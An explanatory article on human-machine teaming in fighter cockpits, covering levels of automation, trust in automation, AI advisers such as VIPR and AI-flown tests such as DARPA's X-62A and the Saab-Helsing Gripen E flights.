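# Human pilots and AI that acts faster than they can follow: teaming, cockpit interfaces and trust

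## What human-machine teaming means in a fast cockpit

In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system share a task. Each can act on its own, and each adjusts to the other. In military aviation, the term covers software that flies the pilot's own aircraft, uncrewed jets that take general orders from a pilot in another aircraft, and programs that propose tactics. These systems can act in less time than a pilot needs to see what has happened. Pilots, engineers and air forces disagree about what the pilot's job should be when that happens.

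In May 2021 an Air National Guard pilot tried an early version of that job in a flight simulator at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In* (Halpern, 2022), an article for The New Yorker, describes the session. An AI flew the simulated fighter through a series of dogfights, which are close, turning fights between aircraft within sight of each other. To simulate directing a larger battle, the pilot played a rudimentary video game on his display panel, in which his eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. An eye tracker in his helmet recorded when and for how long he looked up to see what the AI was doing. If he thought the AI was about to do something dangerous, he could end the fight, which the researchers called "paddling off". In the first fight he called "Paddle" when the opponent came up behind him and prepared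 to shoot, and the computer reset.

The session was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. The laboratory also used the arrangement in flight, in two-seat L-29 jet trainers. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes how a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the control inputs that the AI generated, so that the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying. In December 2022, AI software itself controlled a modified F-16 called the X-62A, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

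The division of labour is the same in all three. DARPA's programme description, *Air Combat Evolution*, gives the person the overall strategy and the choice of targets and weapons, and gives the machine the details of manoeuvre. This may not yet be teaming, because the Iowa pilot adjusted to the AI by glancing up and paddling off, but Halpern's account doesn't describe the AI adjusting to him.

### Three kinds of speed

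People who call an AI too fast for its pilot may have any of three things in mind, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes they mean that the vehicles are fast. Halpern gives speeds of up to 500 miles an hour for the aircraft. Two of them flying head-on at that speed close a mile in under four seconds. A hypersonic vehicle, one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, covers roughly a mile every second on its own. But high speed leaves a pilot short of time only when the warning comes late. If radar picks up the oncoming jet at fifty miles, the pilot has three minutes. This kind of speed also has little to do with AI, since a pilot in a wholly manual jet faces the same closing speeds.

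Fast control means making many small corrections each second. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) describes the usual control structure for spacecraft, which also applies to aircraft. At the top, a person sets a goal. A planner turns the goal into tasks, and lower layers turn the tasks into waypoints, then into positions and attitudes, and finally into commands to the thrusters or control surfaces. Each layer works in a loop, comparing what the vehicle did with what it should have done and correcting at the next step. The lowest layer is called the inner loop, and the one above it is called the outer loop.

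Pilots have worked with fast inner control loops for decades. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the stick and the control surfaces, and the pilot checks whether the nose went where it should, not each correction the computer made. An AI that dogfights also has to handle this level of control, because the same stick movement turns a slow aircraft and a fast one by very different amounts. But an AI that is fast only at this level takes little authority away from the pilot.

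In fast decisions, the machine produces tactics or plans in less time than a person needs to read them. In the US Air Force's DASH 2 exercise of 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. Someone who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly seventeen hours to read one company's output. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that a recommendation took under ten seconds.

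Those programs served battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft from elsewhere, rather than pilots. Similar tools are now starting to reach pilots too. Semafor's *US fighter pilots test taking directions from AI for the first time* describes a trial in which pilots consulted an AI "air battle manager" to confirm their flight path and learn sooner about nearby enemy aircraft. The chief executive of Raft AI, which makes the product, claims that it cuts the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds.

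A dogfight combines fast vehicles, fast control and fast planning, which is perhaps why people treat them as the same problem. Better sensors give a pilot more time to respond to a fast vehicle, and a pilot can supervise fast control by checking its results. Neither helps much when a machine changes its plan twice before the pilot has finished reading the first version.

### From noticing to acting

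A pilot who has to step in must notice a change, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. The Iowa pilot later described going through this sequence in one of his fights. He saw the opposing aircraft and judged that it was starting to turn towards him. He had "two decisions I could make", to let the fight run or to stop it, and he paddled off. In a real aircraft, the pilot must also wait for the aircraft to respond.

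How long this takes depends heavily on what the pilot was paying attention to beforehand. A pilot flying by hand already knows how fast the aircraft is going, where the opponent was a moment ago and what the last turn was meant to achieve, while one who has spent the past minute on eight blue aircraft has to work all of this out first. Phil Chu, an engineer who advises ACE, told Halpern that if the display could show pilots the AI's next four seconds, that would be "a very long time", which may well be true for a pilot who is already watching.

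Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, calls the mismatch between machine and human reaction times "temporal dissonance". His example is the air bag, which inflates within milliseconds, before the driver can perceive anything. Requiring the driver to approve the inflation would defeat its purpose.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches and can stop the machine, which acts without waiting for permission. A person out of the loop has no part in the action while it happens, as with an air bag. Writers do not use these terms consistently. Halpern reports that under DARPA's plan the pilot will remain "in the loop", monitoring the AI and intervening when necessary, but under the stricter definitions that pilot is on the loop.

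One cockpit can combine all three arrangements. The pilot may have to approve every missile launch, may watch the AI's manoeuvres with a thumb near the switch that stops them, and may have no say in the constant corrections that keep the aircraft stable. Being on the loop also depends on having enough time to intervene. If the action is over before the pilot can notice it, understand it and decide what to do, the pilot is in practice out of the loop, even with a stop switch.

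Engineers wanted finer gradations than these, and the best-known set comes from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people control remote vehicles and their manipulator arms when a computer does part of the work. Its scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one. In the version that later writers mostly use, the computer at level five carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before going ahead. At level ten it decides and acts without regard to the person. The step from five to six moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. This matters in a fast cockpit because if the pilot is too busy to respond, the computer will carry out its choice at level six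 but not at level five.

A single ladder is flawed because it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed that designers first ask which function a machine performs, and only then how much of that function to automate. It distinguished four functions, which closely follow the pilot's own sequence.

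| Function | The pilot's step | A cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Noticing | The radar finds an aircraft and puts it on the display |
| Analysing information | Understanding | Software projects that aircraft's path and warns that it is turning to attack |
| Selecting a decision | Deciding | Software recommends a hard turn to the left |
| Carrying out the action | Acting | The autopilot flies the turn |

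A designer can set the level of automation separately for each function. A cockpit might automate the first two almost completely, only make recommendations for the third, and leave the fourth to the pilot. The ACE arrangement needs two profiles, because the machine performs all four functions when manoeuvring but the pilot still decides which target to choose. A single rating such as "level seven" would therefore convey very little about such an aircraft.

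### Bainbridge's argument

Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human work as well as taking it over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but also had aircraft in mind.

Bainbridge's argument starts from the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, including the hardest one, taking over when the automatic system fails. At that moment something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than usual. But manual skill fades without use, particularly the timing and the feel for how large a correction to make. An expert who has spent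 years watching a machine may therefore be a novice at controlling it by hand. An operator who has to take over in a hurry also lacks knowledge of the current situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge called the task of monitoring an automated system "impossible" for a human operator, for two reasons. People cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. And when a computer decides faster than a person, using more criteria, no person can check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see what that is worth if the designer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

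The argument's point about boredom applies less to a fighter. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the new supervisory jobs as having a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. The pilot in Iowa had plenty to do, but he had trouble dividing his attention between the AI and everything else, a difficulty that Smith and Schnell (2026) describe in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. The points about lost skill and about checking a faster computer apply fully.

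She also wrote that only a reliable automatic response will do for failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers cannot supply one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her example was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. But an aircraft flown by AI in a close dogfight is more like the reactor, because its failures can also unfold within seconds. She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that the next generation would not have. Today's trials depend on such skills too, because the fighter pilots who judge the AI's dogfighting learned to fly and fight without it.

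### Trust and reliance

No pilot can check every decision the AI makes, so pilots have to trust it to some extent. Trust is a person's expectation that the machine will serve their goals when they are at risk and cannot be certain. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the AI in control or disengaging it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation that doesn't warrant it, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have done the job. They argue that trust guides reliance when fully understanding the machine is impractical. Parasuraman and Riley point out that workload (how much of the pilot's mental capacity the task uses) and risk also affect whether people switch automation on or off. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust is relying on the machine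 where the pilot would do better, and undertrust is refusing to rely on it where the machine would do better.

The Iowa pilot's case shows why it is useful to distinguish trust from reliance. He stopped at least one fight in which he was in no imminent danger, which looks like undertrust. Yet he thought the autonomy "was cool", and he explained that he was looking for his limits with it: "What is too conservative, and what is going to get me killed." An observer who had only his paddle calls could not have told whether he was suspicious of the autonomy or curious about it.

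### Four views of the pilot's role

Four views of what the pilot should do have serious defenders. The first is that the AI should advise and the pilot decide. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article by the Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso, is closest to this view. Ichaso finds it hard to imagine a person managing an air battle as a passenger, and easier to imagine one who flies with better information and warnings. The second view, which is ACE's, is that the pilot should set goals and the AI should fly. The third is that the machine should act alone when there is too little time for anyone to approve or veto its action, as an air bag does. Ichaso also allows for this in particular circumstances, such as a threat to the aircraft's survival, so the views can be combined. The fourth is that designers should limit the machine's speed to what people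 can supervise. This view rests on Bainbridge's point that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

These camps disagree partly about values, above all about who should answer for a death, but much of their disagreement is about four questions of fact. Can a pilot step in in time? The third camp assumes that this is impossible in the shortest emergencies, and the fourth would forbid the AI to act faster than the pilot can follow. Can the cockpit show what the AI is doing without overloading the pilot? Pilots can't use advice they have no time to read, or sensibly veto a manoeuvre they don't understand. Can anyone measure a pilot's trust and match it to the AI's reliability? This match matters most when the pilot hands over the flying and turns to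 other work. Does a pilot with an AI do better than the AI alone? If not, the first two camps can't claim better performance and would have to argue for the pilot on grounds of responsibility.

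## The view that the AI should advise and the pilot should decide

This view divides the work by what the person and the machine are each good at. A pilot knows why the flight matters, what the commander would accept and who will be held responsible for the outcome. A computer can search hundreds of pages of manuals in seconds and keep track of an aircraft that the pilot has forgotten. So the computer should search, keep track of aircraft and warn the pilot, who should decide and fly.

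The arrangement also avoids most of the problems Bainbridge described, because pilots who never hand over the flying don't lose their skill or have to take over in a hurry. The machine's mistakes also do less harm than they would if it were flying, because the pilot can reject a bad recommendation before it affects the aircraft's path.

DARPA made the first large attempt at such an adviser, the Pilot's Associate, in the 1980s as part of its AI programme, Strategic Computing. DARPA meant it to help aircraft commanders with all their decisions in the cockpit, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a design with five parts. One assessed the situation, one assessed the state of the aircraft's systems, two made plans, and the fifth exchanged information with the pilot.

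These parts were expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules. Engineers had to write rules for each kind of situation in advance, which limited the adviser because an opponent in air combat tries to create situations that nobody has prepared for. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), a paper on the programme, lists speech processing and parallel processing among the technologies that DARPA wanted to test through it, so the adviser also relied on computing technology that was still being researched. Payne (1988) describes an early demonstration in which engineers ran four prototype expert systems on a specialised computer and connected them to a flight simulator.

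### How VIPR chooses when to interrupt

Newer advisers learn from data much of what engineers once had to write as rules. One of the most ambitious is VIPR (Virtual Intelligent Peer-Reasoning agent), which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built over three years. It is supposed to catch critical new information that the pilot misses. In APL's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat*, John Winder, who co-leads the project, says that fighter pilots have to be very confident, and that this can give them tunnel vision that makes them miss such information.

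VIPR begins by estimating what the pilot knows and intends. It can't observe this directly, and pilots seldom state it aloud, so it uses a recurrent conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few hidden variables, from which it can rebuild the original. "Variational" means that each hidden variable is a spread of probable values instead of a single number, "conditional" that the network also takes the circumstances into account, and "recurrent" that it carries information forward from one moment to the next. The model encodes the pilot's observations, beliefs and decisions.

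VIPR also predicts what the opponents will do. It uses a graph neural network, which represents each aircraft as a point and the relations between aircraft as links, and forecasts how the whole pattern will change. Most neural networks take a fixed number of inputs, so VIPR uses another network, based on the same architecture as ChatGPT, to handle aircraft entering or leaving the fight.

The last step is to compare the two estimates. Suppose the software predicts that an aircraft on the left is about to attack, while its model of the pilot indicates that the pilot is busy with a target on the right and hasn't noticed. The software warns the pilot because of that mismatch. If the pilot has already begun to react, a warning would only take up time.

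This is a sensible answer to the complaint that cockpit alarms go off whether or not anyone needs them. But it depends on correctly inferring what the pilot has noticed, and a pilot who has seen an aircraft and judged it harmless may behave just like one who has missed it. The Iowa pilot's paddle calls were ambiguous in the same way.

The evidence APL offered in 2024 was anecdotal. Former pilots on the team had walked away from the simulation "with smiles on their faces". Winder, who is not a pilot, said he survives for perhaps eight seconds on his own but can survive and win with VIPR. However, VIPR can also fly the aircraft itself and control several uncrewed squad mates, and Winder doesn't say which it was doing when he won. If the software was flying, his win doesn't show that advice helps. APL was preparing a more formal evaluation with human pilots at the time.

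### Searching the manual in an emergency

A simpler adviser has already been through a controlled flight trial. Beach, in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes an iPad assistant that helps pilots diagnose faults. When a warning light comes on, a pilot normally leafs through checklists and manuals. The assistant instead uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a set of documents for relevant passages and has a language model write an answer based on them, all within seconds. The Stanford team also worked to reduce the risk that the model would make things up.

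The team first used a full-motion simulator at Stanford to stage rare or cascading failures that would be too dangerous in flight. Then 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures.

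Comparing pilots with themselves removes much of the effect of individual skill, but a pilot who meets the same failure twice will probably diagnose it faster the second time, and two different failures may not be equally hard. Experimenters usually deal with this by varying between pilots the order of the conditions and which failure is paired with each. The participants were also training to be test pilots, so they may be better than most pilots at handling unfamiliar equipment.

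In early 2026, FlightGlobal reported that the researchers were still analysing the trial's results and planned to publish a paper. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights had helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The team has since built a version that talks to pilots and can process images.

A document-based assistant can search the aircraft's own manual, which gives it a clear advantage over a language model that answers from general knowledge. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and compares their actions with the aircraft's operating handbook. The agents left out steps in some of their repeated runs. They also departed from the correct procedure when their general knowledge conflicted with the aircraft's requirements. Searching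 the manual should help with these conflicts, but it may not prevent the omissions. Omissions are arguably worse in an adviser, because a pilot in a hurry will notice a strange instruction more easily than a missing one.

### What pilots would hand over

Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and in Bordeaux, were designing an assistant for airliners with only one pilot on board. For *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, they asked pilots which tasks they would delegate to an AI. The pilots did not want to hand everything over. They wanted enough information to make decisions themselves when time was short.

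The team then tested several ways of giving that information. Twenty-two pilots each flew a difficult approach to Bremen alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. They started their descent with about 50 minutes of fuel, then had to break off the landing because a truck was on the runway. The wind shifted, part of the electrical system failed, and they had to land on a different runway before the fuel ran out. Some pilots had no assistant. Others had one that answered only when asked, one that volunteered information, or one that volunteered information and explained it. The last two also showed visual cues through augmented-reality glasses. A hidden person played the AI, so the experiment tested how pilots reacted to a capable adviser, not what any real software could do.

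Ten more pilots, from normal two-person crews, served as a baseline. Pilots with the explaining assistant averaged 22 on a questionnaire about situation awareness (the pilot's grasp of what is going on), compared with 15.1 for the baseline group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Workload did not differ significantly either. If the assistants had no effect on workload, differences at least as large as those observed would occur about half the time.

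Minaskan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assistants that volunteered information improved awareness. The assistants may have helped, but the experiment can't establish that. Each group had only five to seven pilots, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The groups were also badly matched in age, with an average of 48 for pilots who had the explaining assistant and 28 for those who had no assistant.

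The interviews are therefore the study's best support for the advisory view, though pilots have an obvious interest in remaining necessary. Some fighter pilots would also give AI more than an advisory role. The Cipher Brief interviewed two fighter pilots after DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an AI beat a human F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulation. Tucker Hamilton, a test pilot, expected future fighters to keep a pilot who is fully engaged in decisions, because AI systems have limitations and "that's exactly where the operator comes in". Philip Breedlove, a retired general who flew F-16s, denied that fighter pilots would refuse to give up control, and thought they would embrace the technology if it made them more effective in a fight. He could imagine a pilot confirming the target and then handing the engagement over to the machine completely.

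### Where the European regulator draws the line

Aviation regulators also distinguish between advising and acting. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by who decides and who acts. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, describes Levels 1 to 3 in detail. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, also lists a Level 0.

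| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with the AI |
| 1A: augmentation | Supports the person in taking in information | Decides and acts |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the person choose decisions and actions | Decides and acts |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Directs, oversees and can override at any time |
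| 2B: collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, with tasks changing hands as needed | Directs, oversees and can override at any time |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts | Has no part in it |

Level 1 corresponds to the advisory view. Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, doesn't distinguish between a pilot in the loop and one on the loop. Some systems also belong to more than one level. VIPR would be at Level 1B when it warns the pilot, and at Level 2 or 3 when it takes the controls to save the pilot's life.

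EASA's scheme supports the argument from responsibility. The agency believes that present accountability arrangements still work at Levels 1 and 2, where the person keeps full oversight, but that Level 3 will need separate consideration because authority passes to the machine. But its conference paper argues that putting someone "in the loop" isn't enough without a workable role that includes training, alerts and a means of override and recovery. The paper suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the person can realistically perform the expected role when something goes wrong.

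Keeping the pilot in charge doesn't make approval easy, either. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA planned at first to accept machine learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which engineers assign where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The paper covered only models that stop learning before approval, and it left out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. VIPR uses reinforcement learning in one of its networks, so a civil version would have fallen outside the guidance.

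EASA had not turned any of this into binding rules for cockpits by September 2026. Its first proposal, published on 10 November 2025, contains specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not issued its responses by 10 September. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August.

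According to the concept paper, EASA based its levels on the plans of industry, where most companies intend to start with assistance, move on to teaming and finally seek more autonomy. This is awkward for people who want the pilot's role to stay at Level 1, because those companies see advice as a first stage. The US Air Force is paying for later stages while it tests Stanford's assistant. FlightGlobal reports a $174 million deal with Reliable Robotics for a system that automates every phase of flight in a Cessna 208B Caravan.

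### When there is time to take advice

Advice does nothing until the pilot has heard, understood and acted on it. At an ordinary speaking pace, a ten-word warning takes about four seconds, long enough for two jets flying head-on to get a mile closer. The pilot still has to decide and move the stick, and by the time the aircraft turns, the opponent may have turned too, making the advice wrong.

Designers can shorten the message to a tone or an arrow on the display, but this makes the advice harder to judge. EASA's definition of explainability requires information with both appropriate detail and appropriate timing, and in a close dogfight a designer may have to choose between them. A pilot who just follows the arrow is carrying out the machine's decision by hand, more slowly than the autopilot would. The pilot still has the formal power to refuse, but people under pressure may accept advice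 without checking it.

Advice suits diagnosis and planning much better. The pilots approaching Bremen had minutes to weigh the runway, the wind, the electrical fault and the fuel, and an adviser could have done the calculations while they considered what mattered most. Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, has designed its cockpit assistant for this kind of work. Ryan describes it as helping crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Such a tool would probably be of little use in the middle of a hard turn.

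Defenders of the advisory view have a good reply, which is that the AI can give its advice before the fast phase begins. Airline crews already work out before take-off the speed above which they will continue even if an engine fails, because nobody could do the calculation during the take-off run. In a fighter, the AI could likewise propose a plan while the opponent is still fifty miles and three minutes away, including what to do if the opponent turns or fires. The pilot would have time to question and change it. Planning software is already fast enough to update such a plan many times before the aircraft meet.

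The comparison with take-off is limited because an opponent in a fight tries to surprise the pilot. If the opponent has three reasonable choices at each of five moments, the fight can unfold in 243 ways, and no pilot can memorise an answer to each. Early advice will therefore help most with the first decisions, such as whether to fight and from what height, speed and direction to enter. Such advice could be more useful than any given during the fight.

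The machine could store all 243 answers, and the pilot might approve the plan in advance and let the software carry out whichever part fits what the opponent does. But then the pilot would be giving the machine general orders and leaving it to fly, as in DARPA's ACE programme.

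## The view that the pilot should set goals and the AI should fly

The second camp recommends general orders of this kind, both for the pilot's own jet and for the uncrewed aircraft beside it. Its defenders divide the work by time scale. The AI handles whatever has to happen within seconds, such as turning to keep an opponent in view, while the pilot decides matters that take minutes, such as which fight to join and when to go home.

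Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave the usual reason for this division of labor in December 2023. He said the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something and an AI takes a microsecond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. That comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the aircraft takes far longer than a microsecond to respond, whoever is flying. Still, each move in a dogfight is a response to the one before, so a human pilot loses time on every move. Those tenths of a second hardly matter for decisions that play out over several minutes. A pilot who has to choose between defending a tanker and chasing a bomber will usually gain more from thinking for thirty seconds than from choosing at once.

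Kendall added that a person may watch what the AI is doing but will lose if they try to intervene. People who think the pilot should set goals can accept this about a single turn, because they would have the pilot change the goal and leave the turns to the AI.

US Air Force doctrine is compatible with both this view and the advisory view. In April 2025 the service published Doctrine Note 25-1, "Artificial Intelligence". According to Aerospace America's summary, the Air Force will use AI through human-machine teaming to amplify what its people can do.

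### Delegation by plays

Researchers often call this way of giving orders "delegation by plays". The term comes from American football, where the quarterback calls a named play and the other players already know their parts. A pilot likewise names a goal and sets limits, and the software fills in the steps. The pilot can change or cancel the play while it is running.

Suppose a fighter pilot wants a drone to watch the sky to the north. On a tablet, the pilot selects the drone, chooses "patrol" and touches a point forty miles ahead. The pilot then sets limits, telling the drone to stay above 20,000 feet, keep south of a border and hold fire. All this might take fifteen seconds.

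The drone's software first checks whether the drone can comply. If the drone is short of fuel, or if every route to the point crosses the border, the software should refuse the order and give the reason. Otherwise it lays out an oval track with sides twenty miles long. At 480 miles an hour, the drone arrives in five minutes and flies each side in two and a half. Lower layers of software turn the track into headings and bank angles, then into movements of the control surfaces. The lowest layer might make fifty corrections a second, or 30,000 in ten minutes, without the pilot having to think about any of them.

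If an unknown aircraft appears to the east, the pilot can drag the oval ten miles that way, and the software replans within the same limits. The pilot can also cancel the patrol, but the drone then needs another task, such as flying back to the pilot's side. Designers have to choose that task beforehand, because a jet can't stop in mid-air and wait for instructions.

In this example the pilot is in the loop when giving the order and on the loop afterwards. The pilot's control over the drone also depends heavily on the limits. If the software lets the drone drift across the border while repositioning for a better view, the pilot may notice too late to prevent it.

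### What the X-62A flights tested

Much of the flight evidence for this view comes from ACE's X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA skipped a planned phase of flying the AI in smaller aircraft first, which saved a year or more according to Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager. In December 2022, AI programs from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major problems, although some results differed from those in simulation.

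The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. Over that period, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The engineers sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

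In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in just over a second.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the AI independently. Kohler writes that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The Air Force made this claim only about the dogfights, not all 21 flights.

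The tests also checked whether the AI followed rules. According to a Defense Department summary quoted by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested the software to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. It also had to follow combat training rules and fire only with a clear path to the target. This may be the most useful part of the work for anyone who wants to delegate, since a pilot who sets limits needs software that stays within them.

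Officials would not release the AI's win-loss record, citing national security. Hefron told reporters that asking who won didn't capture the nuance of the testing. A few months earlier, however, Kendall had said after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't specify whether he meant these flights or simulations such as the AlphaDogfight Trials. Without the record or the rules of the test, outsiders can't judge how much the wins mean.

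The flights did not test the division of labour. The person in the X-62A was there to save the aircraft if something went wrong, and had no wider battle to run. The pilots at Iowa had a simulated battle to run, but no AI was flying a real fighter there. DARPA planned to measure trust in the X-62A later in 2023. In April 2024, Hefron still described a dogfight in which a human and an AI pilot fight together as a future milestone. The flights are good evidence that an AI can manoeuvre hard near a crewed aircraft without breaking the rules, but they don't show that a pilot relieved of flying commands a battle any better.

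James Valpiani, then commander of the Air Force Test Pilot School, raised a more practical problem. He said there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. A test team can work around this with a safety pilot and a special aircraft, but an operational squadron can't.

### From one test aircraft to a fleet

Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that Kendall rode in the AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The ride was more a sign of official confidence in the system than new evidence about it.

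An AI that receives only a goal has to find its target through its own sensors, but earlier AI tests relied on simulated target data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the jet. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin doesn't give the number of attempts or say that the T-38 tried to escape, so the tests don't show whether the agent could win a fight.

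Parallel tests put another company's AI agent into the same aircraft. The tests also covered stronger safety rules for keeping autonomous vehicles inside limits that the user sets, according to a Test Pilot School release on EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The patrol order depends on the AI staying inside such limits. The release gives no figures on how well the rules worked.

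By the summer of 2026 the work had also moved beyond the single X-62A. DARPA (2026) describes standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit under a programme called VENOM. The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. These aircraft will be used in DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which deals with fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. Its tests are meant to help prepare for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani, by then the DARPA manager in charge, said many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

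### The AI that flew a Gripen E

In 2025, Saab and the German defence company Helsing let an AI control an ordinary crewed fighter, Saab's Gripen E, in Sweden. The pilot switched on Helsing's air-combat agent, Centaur, which then flew the combat manoeuvres. According to Helsing (2025), a safety pilot could take back control at any time. The Gripen E has only one seat, so the safety pilot was presumably the same person.

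Centaur fought beyond visual range, where aircraft detect each other with sensors and fire missiles from far away. Saab (2025) reports three flights, beginning on 28 May. On the third, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. The team varied the aircraft's starting distance, speeds and angles of approach. It also cut off command-and-control data from outside the aircraft to test how well Centaur performed without it.

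Centaur's inputs resemble a play. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, lists them as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and command-and-control tasks. People set out what they want in the mission plan and what they forbid in the rules of engagement. The agent uses all four inputs to work out how to manoeuvre, when to engage and what to communicate to other aircraft.

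At the point where a real fight would call for a missile, the agent cued the pilot, who decided whether to fire. Helsing says Centaur "gave fire commands to the pilot", although the pilot would usually be the one giving commands. That wording may only be marketing, but a pilot who has not been following the approach has little basis for refusing the cue.

The flights also cast doubt on the idea of dividing work by time scale. Peter Nilsson of Saab compared fighting beyond visual range to "supersonic chess", and much of it consists of decisions about distance and position that take minutes to unfold. Centaur made these decisions, which the simple version of this view would give to the pilot. The pilot kept only the trigger and the switch, while the goals and limits came largely from a plan that people could write before take-off.

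Saab and Helsing have published no win rate. Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft on complex missions, and its vice president for AI, Antoine Bordes, estimated that the agent had gained the equivalent of about fifty years of a pilot's experience in a few hours of simulation. Neither claim measures how Centaur performed against the Gripen D. Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*, so the two companies' accounts aren't independent of each other.

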